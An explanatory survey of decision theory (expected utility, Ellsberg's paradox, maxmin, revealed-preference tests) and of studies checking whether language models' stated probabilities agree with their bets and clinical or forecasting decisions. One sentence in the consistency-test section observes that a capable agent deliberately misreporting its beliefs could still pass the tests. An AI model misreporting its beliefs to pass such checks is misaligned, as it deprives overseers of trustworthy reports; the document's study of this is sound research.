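If a system chooses a bet that pays £10 on a home win over one that pays £10 on a draw, its choice shows that it treats the home win as at least as likely, provided £10 is worth the same to it after either result. Both bets have the same prize, so the system's attitude to risk can't explain the choice.

### From choices to a measure

Each choice of this kind gives an inequality. Preferring a bet on a home win to a bet on a draw means that $P(\text{home})\ge P(\text{draw})$. Preferring the home-win bet to a bet on "draw or away win" means that $P(\text{home})\ge 0.5$. The choices are coherent if a single probability measure satisfies all the inequalities, and a linear program can search for one, as it can for stated probabilities.

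Some conflicts are easy to see without a program. One is a circle of preferences, such as home win over draw, draw over away win and away win over home win. Another is a preference that changes when the same outcome is added to both bets. A system that strictly prefers a bet on a home win to a bet on a draw should also prefer "home or away win" to "draw or away win", because the away win adds the same probability to both bets. With five or more states, however, a ranking of all the events can pass both checks and still fit no probability measure, so the program remains the complete test.

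The system may also have chosen arbitrarily between two bets it values equally. Slightly raising the prize on the rejected bet tests for this. If the system still prefers a bet that pays £10 on a home win to one that pays £10.10 on a draw, it must treat the home win as strictly more likely.

### Expected utility and a weaker standard

Bets with several different prizes bring in the value of the prizes as well as their probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage gave conditions in 1954 under which an agent chooses as if it maximised

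$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

where $f(s)$ is what the bet $f$ pays in state $s$, $u$ is the utility of that payment and $P$ is a single probability measure. This is subjective expected utility. Savage's best-known condition is the *sure-thing principle*: if two bets pay the same as each other in some states, the amount they pay there should not affect the choice between them. In the sum above, those states contribute the same to both bets and cancel.

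In 1992, Mark Machina and David Schmeidler proposed a weaker standard called probabilistic sophistication. An agent that meets it still uses a single probability measure and always prefers a better chance of a better prize, but it need not rank bets by expected utility.

An agent can meet the weaker standard and still break the sure-thing principle. Suppose it assigns probability 0.5 to a home win, 0.3 to a draw and 0.2 to an away win, and values each extra pound at the square of the probability of receiving it. A sure pound is then worth much more to it than a likely one.

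| Bet | Home win | Draw | Away win | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £16 | £0 | £0 | 16 × 0.5² = 4.00 |
| B | £6 | £6 | £0 | 6 × 0.8² = 3.84 |
| C | £16 | £0 | £6 | 6 × 0.7² + 10 × 0.5² = 5.44 |
| D | £6 | £6 | £6 | 6.00 |

The agent prefers A to B. Adding a £6 payout for an away win to both bets turns A into C and B into D, and the agent prefers D to C because D pays £6 for certain. No utility function can produce both preferences, yet the agent used the same three probabilities throughout. A violation of expected utility therefore doesn't show that a system's beliefs fail to fit a single probability measure.

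### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single probability measure can explain. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and each bet below pays £10 or nothing.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| Black | £0 | £10 | £0 |
| Red or yellow | £10 | £0 | £10 |
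| Black or yellow | £0 | £10 | £10 |

Many people prefer "red" to "black", since they know that 30 balls are red but there may be no black ones. They also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", since they know that 60 balls win the former. If these preferences are strict and come from a single measure, the first implies

$$P(\text{red})>P(\text{black}),$$

and the second implies

$$P(\text{black})+P(\text{yellow})>P(\text{red})+P(\text{yellow}).$$

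Subtracting $P(\text{yellow})$ from both sides of the second gives $P(\text{black})>P(\text{red})$, which contradicts the first.

The derivation needs no assumptions about utility or risk, because every bet has the same prize, and it doesn't use the number of red balls. Even the agent that squares its probabilities could not make these choices, since it always bets on the event it considers more likely. The choices therefore violate probabilistic sophistication as well as expected utility. Economists call unknown chances *ambiguity*, and they call this preference for known chances *ambiguity aversion*.

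### Choosing by the worst measure

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's *maxmin* model (1989) accounts for Ellsberg's choices by giving the agent a set of probability measures instead of a single measure. The agent calculates a bet's expected utility under each measure in the set, takes the lowest result as the bet's value, and chooses the bet with the highest value.

Suppose the agent's set includes every measure that gives red a probability of 1/3, black anything from 1/4 to 5/12, and yellow the rest. Suppose also that £10 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0. "Red" is then worth 1/3 under every measure, while "black" is worth only 1/4 under its worst measure, the one with the least black. "Black or yellow" is worth 2/3 under every measure, while "red or yellow" is worth only 7/12 under its worst measure, the one with the least yellow. The agent therefore makes both of Ellsberg's choices,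 using different measures to value "black" and "red or yellow".

A milder version averages the worst case and the best. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, use it for a setting like Ellsberg's urn, in which one state has a known probability of 1/3 and the other two share the remaining 2/3. If $x$ is the payment in the known state, and $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the lower and higher payments in the other two, the bet is worth

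$$\tfrac13u(x)+\tfrac23\bigl[\alpha\,u(x_{\min})+(1-\alpha)\,u(x_{\max})\bigr].$$

With $\alpha=1/2$ this is ordinary expected utility with equal probabilities, and a higher $\alpha$ means more aversion to ambiguity.

Choices can't reveal which set of measures such an agent holds, because a more cautious agent with a smaller set can choose exactly like a less cautious agent with a larger one. For example, an agent with $\alpha=3/4$ that treats every division of the 2/3 between the two unknown states as possible chooses exactly like a pure maxmin agent that allows each of them only probabilities from 1/6 to 1/2. Both agents put a total weight of 1/2 on the worse unknown state and 1/6 on the better one.

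### Is ambiguity aversion irrational?

One argument against ambiguity aversion concerns how an agent responds to new information. Suppose someone draws the ball from Ellsberg's urn and tells the agent whether it is yellow before the agent chooses a bet. If the ball is yellow, the two bets in each pair pay the same. If it isn't, both pairs become the same choice between £10 on red and £10 on black. An agent that then picks the same colour in both cases must go against its original preference in one of them. In that case it would have paid to avoid the news, because the news leads it to choose the bet it originally considered worse. It can keep both preferences only if the £10 it could have won on yellow still affects its choice after it learns that the ball is not yellow.

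Another argument resembles a Dutch book. Suppose the agent holds two tickets, one on "black" and one on "red or yellow", which together pay exactly £10 whatever the colour. It will pay a penny to exchange the first ticket for "red", and another penny to exchange the second for "black or yellow". The new pair also pays exactly £10, so the agent has lost two pence and gained nothing. The argument works only if the agent considers each exchange alone. A maxmin agent that considered both tickets together would see that each pair is worth a sure £10, and would not pay for the exchanges.

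Defenders of ambiguity aversion also have replies to the problem of news. An agent can commit to a plan before the draw, or it can let payments it can no longer receive influence its choices. Their main positive argument is that an agent's bets can reasonably depend on how much evidence it has. The agent knows how many balls are red and almost nothing about how many are black, but a single measure that gives each colour 1/3 would make it indifferent between betting on red and betting on black.

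Someone who defends a single measure can answer that ignorance affects how an agent updates its probabilities. After seeing several black balls drawn and replaced, the agent should raise its probability of black and leave red at 1/3. Similarly, if two people both give heads 0.5, one after two tosses of a coin and the other after forty, the first should update more on further tosses. The dispute is therefore about whether the quality of the evidence should also affect a single bet when the agent will learn nothing from it that it can use.

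Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, uses expected utility as a standard but does not claim it is the only correct one. He regards maxmin as a plausible rival standard for how an agent *should* choose, unlike prospect theory, which describes how people do choose. He also points to philosopher Isaac Levi's theory, in which two acceptable options may be incomparable rather than equally good.

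Even if maxmin is a reasonable standard, people who avoid unknown chances may not be following it. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, offered 27 people the chance to win $10 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. The known urn had 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and the unknown urn had 100 balls, each green or yellow. Subjects could bet on white, green or yellow. They would first see two balls drawn with replacement from the unknown urn, and they had to say in advance which bet they wanted after each possible result.

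The most common plan, chosen by 13 people, was to bet on green after two greens, on yellow after two yellows, and on white after one of each. After one of each, it is better to bet on whichever colour came first. Green-then-yellow and yellow-then-green are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so this bet wins exactly half the time, while white wins 49% of the time. In all, 18 of the 27 people chose plans that another plan beats for every mixture of green and yellow.

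No maxmin agent that considered every mixture to be possible would choose one of these plans, and most other standard models of ambiguity aversion exclude them too. When Kuzmics and colleagues asked what subjects would have chosen without the two draws, 15 of the 17 who had bet on white in both mixed cases said white. This is some evidence that the new design didn't simply confuse them. It also suggests that the same motive drives the ordinary Ellsberg choice, and that this choice isn't a reasoned response to the worst case. With only 27 subjects, the true share choosing such plans could be anywhere from 46% to 83%.

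### Tests on a finite number of choices

Savage's conditions concern every possible pair of bets, but a tester can examine only a limited number of choices. Economists get more information from each choice by letting the agent spend a budget. Suppose a system has 10 points to spend on two kinds of claim. One pays £1 if the home side wins, the other pays £1 if it doesn't, and unspent points are worthless.

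If the system buys one bundle of claims when it had enough points to buy another, its choice reveals that it likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle would have left points to spare, the revealed preference is strict, because the system could have bought that bundle and more. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* rules out cycles of these preferences in which at least one is strict. Andrews explains that, by a theorem of the economist Sydney Afriat, choices satisfy this axiom exactly when they could have come from maximising some utility function over bundles.

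Consider two choices:

| Choice | Price of "home win" | Price of "no home win" | Bundle bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 1 point | 4 "home win", 2 "no home win" |
| 2 | 1 point | 2 points | 2 "home win", 4 "no home win" |

Each bundle costs 10 points at its own prices and only 8 at the other's, so the system has revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other. The contradiction disappears if the system's budget is treated as 8 points each time, or 80% of its actual size. This fraction is Afriat's *critical cost-efficiency index*, or CCEI. A CCEI of 1 normally means the choices are consistent, and 0.8 means the system may have wasted up to a fifth of its budget. The index can miss a violation in which a bundle costs exactly the full budget at another bundle's prices. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random avoids this problem, provided the system always spends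 its whole budget.

Andrews reports that in a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on choices of this kind, higher than people in comparable experiments. He cautions that there were few budgets, each covering only two goods, so violations had little opportunity to appear. In other work he cites, giving a model a specialist role, such as "biotechnology expert", made its choices substantially less consistent.

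A system can have a perfect CCEI even if no single probability measure fits its choices. Suppose that in the second choice the system has 100 points and buys 20 "home win" and 40 "no home win" claims. The two choices no longer contradict each other, because the system could not have afforded the second bundle with 10 points, and the CCEI is 1. But in the first choice it bought more of the more expensive claim. It could have swapped the quantities and bought 2 "home win" and 4 "no home win" claims for 8 points, so it must consider a home win more likely. In the second choice, swapping the quantities would have saved 20 points, so by the same reasoning it must consider a home win *less* likely, and no single measure fits both choices.

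Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the general test in 2015. It applies to expected utility with a concave utility function, meaning that each extra pound is worth no more than the last. Write $p_t(s)$ for the price of a claim on state $s$ in choice $t$, and $x_t(s)$ for the number of claims bought. If the agent is spending its budget in the best way and buys some of every claim, a further point must be equally valuable whichever claim it buys. With a smooth utility function this means that

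$$P(s)\,u'(x_t(s))=\lambda_t\,p_t(s),$$

where $u'$ is the utility of one more pound and $\lambda_t$ is the value of one more point in choice $t$.

Neither $P$, $u$ nor $\lambda_t$ is visible to the tester, so Echenique and Saito's axiom eliminates them. List pairs of purchases with the larger quantity first in each pair. Arrange the list so that every state appears as often in first place as in second, and so does every choice. Now divide the first price in each pair by the second and multiply the results together. The probabilities and the $\lambda_t$ all cancel, leaving only ratios of $u'$ at a larger quantity to $u'$ at a smaller one. With concave utility none of these can exceed 1, so

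$$\prod_i \frac{p_{t_i}(s_i)}{p_{t'_i}(s'_i)}\le 1.$$

In the example, one pair is the 4 "home win" and 2 "no home win" claims from the first choice, and the other pair is the 40 "no home win" and 20 "home win" claims from the second choice. The price ratio is 2 in each pair, so the product is 4, which is above 1, and the axiom fails. The theorem also gives the converse, that if no such list has a product above 1, some measure and some concave utility function explain all the choices.

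A system whose beliefs fit a single probability measure can still violate the axiom if it is risk-seeking, or if it squares its probabilities like the agent above. The two choices in this example are stronger evidence of incoherent beliefs, because the argument from swapping the quantities rules out every probabilistically sophisticated agent.

The axiom can also miss ambiguity aversion. In an example from Dembo and colleagues, adapted here to Ellsberg's urn, black is the cheapest claim, red costs more and yellow is the most expensive, but the agent buys more red than black. When the prices of black and yellow are swapped, it buys more red than yellow. Since red has probability 1/3, the first choice implies that black's probability is below 1/3 and the second implies that yellow's is too, but the two must add up to 2/3. Echenique and Saito's axiom allows any probability measure, however,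 and one that puts red's probability far enough above 1/3 explains both choices. The tester must therefore also require that red's probability be 1/3.

### How people perform

Dembo and colleagues applied such tests to data from an earlier experiment by Ahn and colleagues, in which 154 people each made 50 choices. In each choice, subjects divided a budget among claims on three states. They knew that one state had probability 1/3 and that the other two had a combined probability of 2/3, but not how it was split between them. Each person was paid for one round, chosen at random after the session, and this scheme can hide ambiguity aversion.

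The researchers extended the CCEI to stricter standards. For each standard, they found the largest fraction to which the budgets could be shrunk with the choices still fitting it. Only 20 people made choices perfectly consistent with maximising any utility function, but most came close, and the median CCEI was 0.964. No one's choices fitted expected utility exactly. The table gives the share of people who scored above 0.9 on each standard. The first standard permits ambiguity aversion, because it requires only that a person treat the two states with unknown probabilities alike and prefer better chances of better prizes, so far as the known probabilities determine those chances.

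| Standard | Share scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Any rule that respects the known probabilities | 68.2% |
| Probabilistic sophistication, with 1/3 for each state | 44.8% |
| Weighted average of the worst and best cases | 39.6% |
| Expected utility, with 1/3 for each state | 28.6% |

Replacing the equal probabilities with another single measure made little difference, so the gap between the first two rows is a sign that explaining many people's choices takes more than one measure. Some gap would appear anyway, because a looser standard is easier to meet. Dembo and colleagues therefore simulated people who were probabilistically sophisticated but made random errors. At the same level of error, the gap was larger for the real subjects than for the simulated ones.

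Subjects also varied a great deal. The model that averages worst and best cases explained choices better than probabilistic sophistication for 42.9% of subjects, while probabilistic sophistication did better for 44.8%. One subject, who bought nearly equal amounts of the two unknown claims in almost every round, scored 0.660 on expected utility and 0.852 on the model with worst and best cases. Across all subjects, the best-fitting value of $\alpha$ was usually just above 1/2, which means mild ambiguity aversion.

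A second group of 168 people made the same kind of choices knowing that every state had probability 1/3. They departed from expected utility about as much as the first group did. A low score under unknown probabilities may therefore reflect general inconsistency, so a test of a language model also needs to include choices with known probabilities. A model that scored 0.9 on expected utility in this task would be more consistent than about seven in ten of the people.

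### Language models and the unknown urn

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave open models a much simpler choice between two urns. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 red and black balls in unstated proportions. A red ball from either urn won the same prize, for example $30. The model had to name one urn, and the two options appeared in random order. Most of the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 models tested chose the urn with known proportions almost every time, whereas people show this preference much less uniformly.

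The instruction-tuned version of Olmo3 mostly followed the order of the options, so its even split between the urns is not evidence that it was indifferent. Tak and colleagues could also shift the preference without changing the bets. When they added a signal associated with sadness to the internal activations of Qwen3-4B, the model chose the unknown urn more often, as sad people do. When they told it in the prompt to act sad, it chose that urn slightly less often.

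These choices don't show that the models lack a single measure. A model that gives red a probability of 0.49 in the unknown urn will choose the known one every time. So will a model that gives red exactly 0.5 and breaks ties in favour of the word "known". The near-ceiling rates don't show a strong aversion either, since a tiny preference is enough to produce the same answer every time. A tester can rule out these explanations by asking about both colours and adding a small premium to the unknown urn:

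| Bets on offer | What it means if the model always picks the known urn |
|---|---|
| £10 on red from either urn | Fits one measure, if red is below 0.5 in the unknown urn |
| The same, and separately £10 on black from either urn | Fits one measure, if both colours are exactly 0.5 and ties go to the known urn |
| The same two questions, with £10.50 from the unknown urn | Fits no measure |
| One question: £10 at a known 49% chance, or £10 on a colour of the model's choice from the unknown urn | Fits no measure |

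In the third row, a model that refuses the extra 50p must consider each colour less than 50% likely, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. Raising the premium until the model switches would measure how strong its aversion is.

The last row is the design that Kuzmics and colleagues used, without the two preliminary draws. It has a further advantage for language models. When a prompt names the winning colour, a model may suspect that whoever filled the urn put in few balls of that colour. Its answers to a prompt that names red and another that names black may then both be reasonable, but come from different measures. Letting the model pick the colour rules out this explanation. The contradiction also appears in a single answer, so the tester doesn't have to assume that two separate conversations reflect the same beliefs.

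Helzner gave models a much wider range of urn bets but, as he acknowledges, his analysis can't detect ambiguity aversion. He estimated how closely GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet follow expected utility. His statistical model assumes that an option with expected utility $\eta$ is chosen with probability proportional to $e^{k\eta}$. Choices are random when the sensitivity $k$ is zero and approach perfect maximisation as $k$ grows. The models chose among 30 gambles with prizes from $0 to $3 and three levels of ambiguity. They also chose which of 30 insurance claims to investigate. Each model made about 300 choices per task at each of five settings of *temperature*, which controls how random its output is.

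Sensitivity clearly changed with temperature in two of the four combinations of model and task. GPT-4o's sensitivity on the insurance claims fell as the temperature rose, with a 0.99 probability that the trend was real. The result for Claude on the same task was inconclusive, because the study could have detected only an effect large enough to roughly halve Claude's sensitivity.

This analysis couldn't detect ambiguity aversion because Helzner estimates the beliefs along with the sensitivity. His model allows a separate pattern of beliefs for each of the 30 gambles and doesn't require the probabilities for different colours from one urn to add up to 1. If GPT-4o avoided both a bet on black and a bet on yellow, the analysis could assign a low chance of winning to each. The models also wrote an assessment of every gamble before choosing between the assessments, so the sensitivity describes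 the two steps together.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, included an item on ambiguity among 16 questions from research on human judgement. They put each question 100 times to 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the six questions about preferences, the larger and newer models gave more human-like answers. Most of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched the typical human error on five of the six, and most of GPT-4's did on three. These totals also cover other effects, such as the distortion of known probabilities, so they do not measure ambiguity aversion alone.

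For biases that appear only across several scenarios, Bini and colleagues put all the scenarios in one prompt and treated each reply as a separate participant. Ellsberg's paradox needs this arrangement because none of his choices is inconsistent on its own, and combining answers from different conversations could create a contradiction. For example, if the model gave black a low probability in half the conversations and yellow a low probability in the other half, the pooled answers could show an aversion to both colours, even though the answers within each conversation fitted a single probability measure.

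## Whether stated probabilities agree with bets and decisions

The checks on stated probabilities and the tests on choices each use only one kind of data, so neither can detect a system whose stated probabilities fit one measure and whose bets fit another. Detecting this conflict requires an assumption about how beliefs lead to choices, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

### One refused bet

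Suppose a system with £100 gives a home win a probability of 0.6 but refuses to stake £50 on it at even odds. The system would win or lose £50, so the bet breaks even on average at a probability of 0.5 and gains £10 on average at 0.6.

Risk aversion could explain the refusal. A system that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, for example, would turn down any even-odds bet on this match that risked more than about 39% of its money. Or the system may act on a probability of 0.45 and state 0.6 for some other reason, perhaps because its training rewarded confident answers. It may also believe 0.6 but get the decision rule wrong, for instance by misreading the odds. A few more offers would help to separate these explanations:

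| Explanation | £50 against a home win, at even odds | 1p on a home win, at even odds | £50 at even odds on a known 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected log wealth | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| Counts every loss double | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Uses the worst probability in a range from 0.45 to 0.75 | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts, if not risk-averse |
| Acts on a probability of 0.45 | Accepts, if not risk-averse | Refuses | Accepts, if not risk-averse |
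| Misapplies the decision rule | Depends on the mistake | Depends on the mistake | Probably makes the same mistake |

The offer of a bet can also change the system's belief. Someone who proposes a bet at even odds may know something about the match, and a system that takes this into account can reasonably lower its probability before it answers.

### Bets on 366 forecasting questions

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, 2025) compared stated probabilities with bets in the same seven models they tested on diabetes records. They took 366 questions from Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have at least $100 billion in revenue in 2027. They first measured each model's probability for the event in two ways, as the probability it gave the token "T" (for "this will happen") and as a number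 it wrote. In a separate prompt, they gave the model $100 and a market price for the event, warned that the market might be wrong, and required it to bet.

Half of the bets came with instructions to maximise a linear utility function and half with instructions to maximise a logarithmic one. With linear utility, any favourable bet deserves the whole $100. With logarithmic utility, a model whose belief $p$ is above the market price $m$ should bet only part of its capital on "yes", namely the share

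$$\frac{p-m}{1-m}.$$

If "yes" is priced at 0.454 and the model assigns it a probability of 0.554, the model should stake $18.30 on "yes" under logarithmic utility (the *Kelly criterion*) and $100 under linear utility.

Pal and colleagues first checked whether the models could apply these rules by having them bet on a fair coin, with a market price for heads of 0.25 or 0.75. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash made exactly the right bet every time. GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small and Llama 3.1 8B always chose the right side, but not always the right amount. Gemma 2 9B chose the wrong side in two of the four cases. One of the worked examples in the coin prompt recommends $13.30 where the Kelly formula gives $40, which may explain some of the wrong amounts but not Gemma's bets on the wrong side.

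On the Metaculus questions, each model bet on the side its stated probability favoured at most 79% of the time, across all the readouts and utility functions tested. The GPT models bet against their stated beliefs more than half the time. Under logarithmic utility, the amounts most models bet were also further from the best bet, on average, than betting nothing would have been.

The bets agreed with one another much better than with the stated probabilities. A model's choices of side under linear and logarithmic utility had a correlation of around 90%. By comparison, a match rate of 79% corresponds to a correlation of 58% if both sides come up equally often. The bets were therefore far from random, but they did not necessarily reflect beliefs. A model that always bet on "no", or always on the less likely outcome, would also choose the same side under both utility functions.

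Some of the mismatch could arise because token probabilities may reflect a verdict instead of a degree of belief, as with the diabetes records. Suppose a model considers an event 70% likely but gives "T" a probability near 1. At a market price of 0.85, it would bet on "yes" if it followed its token probability and on "no" if it followed its belief. Written probabilities avoid this problem, yet the models bet against those as well.

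The market price is a more serious complication, because the models saw it only when they placed their bets. Suppose a model starts at 0.60, sees a price of 0.50, treats it as good evidence, and moves to 0.52. It should still bet on "yes", but if its estimates vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.05, it will bet on "no" about one time in three. Learning from the price could therefore push the match rate down towards 50%, but not below it, so it does not explain the GPT models' results.

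Better-calibrated models did not clearly bet more consistently. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between calibration and betting consistency ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, depending on the readout and the utility function. With so few models, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.79 to be distinguishable from chance.

Pal and colleagues also studied decisions without odds. They asked models trivia questions and offered a search tool that would give the right answer, to be used only if the model was unsure. A consistent model should search more often when its stated confidence is lower, whatever its threshold for searching. For most models this relationship was weak, and it was almost absent for Mistral's written confidence and Llama's token probabilities.

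In a third experiment they challenged the model's answer, for example by telling it that the answer was incorrect, and recorded whether it changed its answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most likely to keep the answers they were confident in and change the others. This test is harder to interpret, since a user's objection is also evidence, and a model may have good reason to defer to some users.

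### Contracts at even odds

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found much closer agreement between stated probabilities and decisions. They offered models a series of nine contracts, each for a programming task. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure, so each contract was an even-odds bet on the model's own success. They chose the tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to do the next one, and ran 512 such series.

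Every model overestimated its chances of success, but its decisions were consistent with maximising expected utility given those estimates. The overestimates were the main reason the models lost potential profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures and was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate and roughly broke even.

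Sonnet's stated probability of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. Like the system in the football example, it often stated a probability above one half and turned down an even-odds bet. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. If a model accepts only when its estimate is above 0.80, and many of its estimates drop from 0.82 to 0.78, its acceptances fall sharply. But the same pattern would appear if repeated failures lowered the probability Sonnet acted on more than the probability it stated. Choosing between these explanations requires independent evidence about Sonnet's attitude to risk.

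Barkan and colleagues' design also favours agreement, because they asked for the probability and the decision in the same conversation, and the model could make its decision fit the number it had just given. This tests whether a model can act on a probability it has stated. Pal and colleagues compared answers from different prompts, which tests whether a model's answers follow the same probability when nothing reminds it of that probability.

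### Two conditions that hold for any utility

A tester can check whether a model's stated probabilities explain its decisions, even without knowing the model's attitude to risk or how bad it considers different mistakes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) derive two conditions for testing this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. In the setting they study, a model sees a patient's record and separately states the probability $p$ that the patient has an illness and chooses an action $a$. It can diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

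The first condition is that the action must carry no information about the illness beyond what the stated probability already gives:

$$P(\text{ill}\mid p,a)=P(\text{ill}\mid p).$$

Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 30% probability of being ill. If 45% of those it diagnoses turn out to be ill, but only 20% of the others, the model has used information about the illness that its stated probability leaves out. A model that acted on the stated probability might still diagnose some of these patients and not others, but only at random. The condition that the diagnoses add no information beyond the stated probability doesn't require calibration. If 50% of the patients in both groups are ill, the stated 30% is wrong but the condition holds.

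Unlike most of the tests described so far, this one requires data on outcomes. It also assumes that the value of an action depends only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Without that assumption, any behaviour would count as rational, because a model could be said to prefer diagnosing exactly the patients it diagnoses.

Even an agent that states a random number and then picks an action at random satisfies the first condition, because its actions carry no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that choices must change with the stated probability. As its stated probability of illness rises, the model should shift towards actions that are relatively better for people who are ill.

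With three actions, the tester can't check this one action at a time, because deferrals may reasonably become more common and then less common as the probability rises. Let $q_a(p)$ be the share of cases with stated probability $p$ in which the model takes action $a$. Let $d_a$ be how much better that action is when the patient is ill than when the patient is well. The condition is that some set of values $d_a$, not all equal, makes

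$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a$$

rise with $p$ whenever the choice shares change. Suppose $d_a$ is 0 for ruling the illness out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it:

| Stated probability | Rules out | Defers | Diagnoses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |
| 40% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.45 |
| 70% | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.80 |

The sum rises throughout, so this model passes. In practice, a linear program chooses the $d_a$ to make the smallest increase as large as possible, and the model fails only if no values make the sum rise throughout.

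Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions together are the strongest that can be required without further assumptions. If both hold, some nearly rational agent that truly believed the stated probabilities would have produced the same data. Nearly rational agents here include those that sometimes choose at random, those that balance expected utility against a default policy, and some that guard against the worst case. A sufficiently capable agent that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also satisfy both conditions.

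A model can pass these tests even if it acts on different probabilities from the ones it states. When there are only two states, such as ill and well, both conditions depend only on how the stated probabilities rank the cases. A model that passes would therefore still pass if it halved every probability before stating it. A model that stated 0.6 but bet as if it believed 0.45 would also pass, as long as its stated probabilities ranked the cases in the same order as the probabilities it acted on. The tests can show that stated probabilities are missing something, but determining which probabilities the model acts on requires knowing the stakes.

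### Clinical decisions by four models

Yamin and colleagues applied the conditions to structural heart disease, diabetes, and two sets of simulated cases that a paediatric expert designed, one about fever and one about crying infants. They used 200 cases in each setting and asked each question five times. All 16 combinations of model and setting failed a formal test of the first condition. To measure how large the failures were, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the illness from the stated probability alone, then added the action as a second predictor. The table shows the percentage by which adding the action reduced the squared error.

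| Setting | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4 | 9.9 | 22.4 | 14.6 |
| Crying | 6.3 | 6.9 | −3.5 | 11.1 |
| Fever | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 15.2 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is a fair description of the averages and of three of the four settings, but in the heart disease setting, the actions of GPT-5 and DeepSeek contained a good deal of information that their stated probabilities lacked.

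The models did better on the second condition. Choices clearly moved in the right direction in 9 of the 16 combinations. In another 6, the data were consistent with the condition but did not strictly confirm it. Only Llama's decisions about fever violated it.

Noise in the stated probabilities could cause the first condition to fail even when a model acts sensibly on its beliefs. Suppose a model believes that one patient has a 20% chance of being ill and another has a 40% chance, but sometimes writes 30% for both. In a separate conversation, it diagnoses the illness only in patients like the second. Among all patients with a stated 30%, those it diagnoses will be ill more often, because the diagnosis also depends on the model's underlying belief. Rounding has the same effect. In both cases, the model has a single belief about each patient, which guides its decision but is reported imperfectly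 by the stated probability.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) later used the same four settings to infer from the models' decisions how much weight they gave to each kind of error. If a missed illness is $k$ times as bad as a false alarm, diagnosing is better than ruling out when $p$ is above $1/(k+1)$. A model that begins to diagnose at a stated 20% therefore acts as if a missed illness were four times as bad. But if the probability guiding its decisions is 40% whenever it states 20%, the ratio is only 1.5. The decisions are the same in both cases, so the accuracy of the estimated ratio depends on how closely the stated probabilities match the ones guiding the decisions.

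The models were poor at describing the losses that best fitted their own decisions, and they had trouble adopting losses specified in the prompt. A model can therefore make a choice that is inconsistent with its stated probability because it doesn't apply the specified losses.

### One latent belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat every answer as a noisy sign of an underlying belief. They asked nine models for 16 answers about each of 500 cases in three domains:

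- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease;
- whether a certain player is a werewolf in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles;
- which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average outcome.

Three of the 16 answers report a likelihood, as a number, as one of five ranges, or as a verbal rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 are yes/no decisions. One has no stated stakes, and the remaining 12 are four decisions that each appear in three equivalent forms:

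| Act if the probability is at least | Bet on the event | Cost of a missed case |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | Win 2 points or lose 1 | 2 times a false alarm |
| 20% | Win 4 points or lose 1 | 4 times a false alarm |
| 10% | Win 9 points or lose 1 | 9 times a false alarm |
| 5% | Win 19 points or lose 1 | 19 times a false alarm |

The rows match because a bet that wins $r$ points with probability $p$ and otherwise loses one has an expected gain of $rp-(1-p)$, which is positive when $p$ is above $1/(r+1)$. An agent that maximises expected points should give the same answer in all three columns.

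The statistical model gives each case one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1. The stated probability varies around $z$. For decision $j$, the log-odds of answering yes are

$$\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0.$$

The model is therefore more likely to act when $z$ is higher. Its effective threshold for that decision is the value of $z$ at which it acts half the time.

Smolin and Wilder estimated $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood reports and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions and predicted the reports. They measured *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction ranks correctly, which is 0.5 for guessing. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions,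 so one belief per case was enough for this purpose. In the best models, a single written probability had more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers together.

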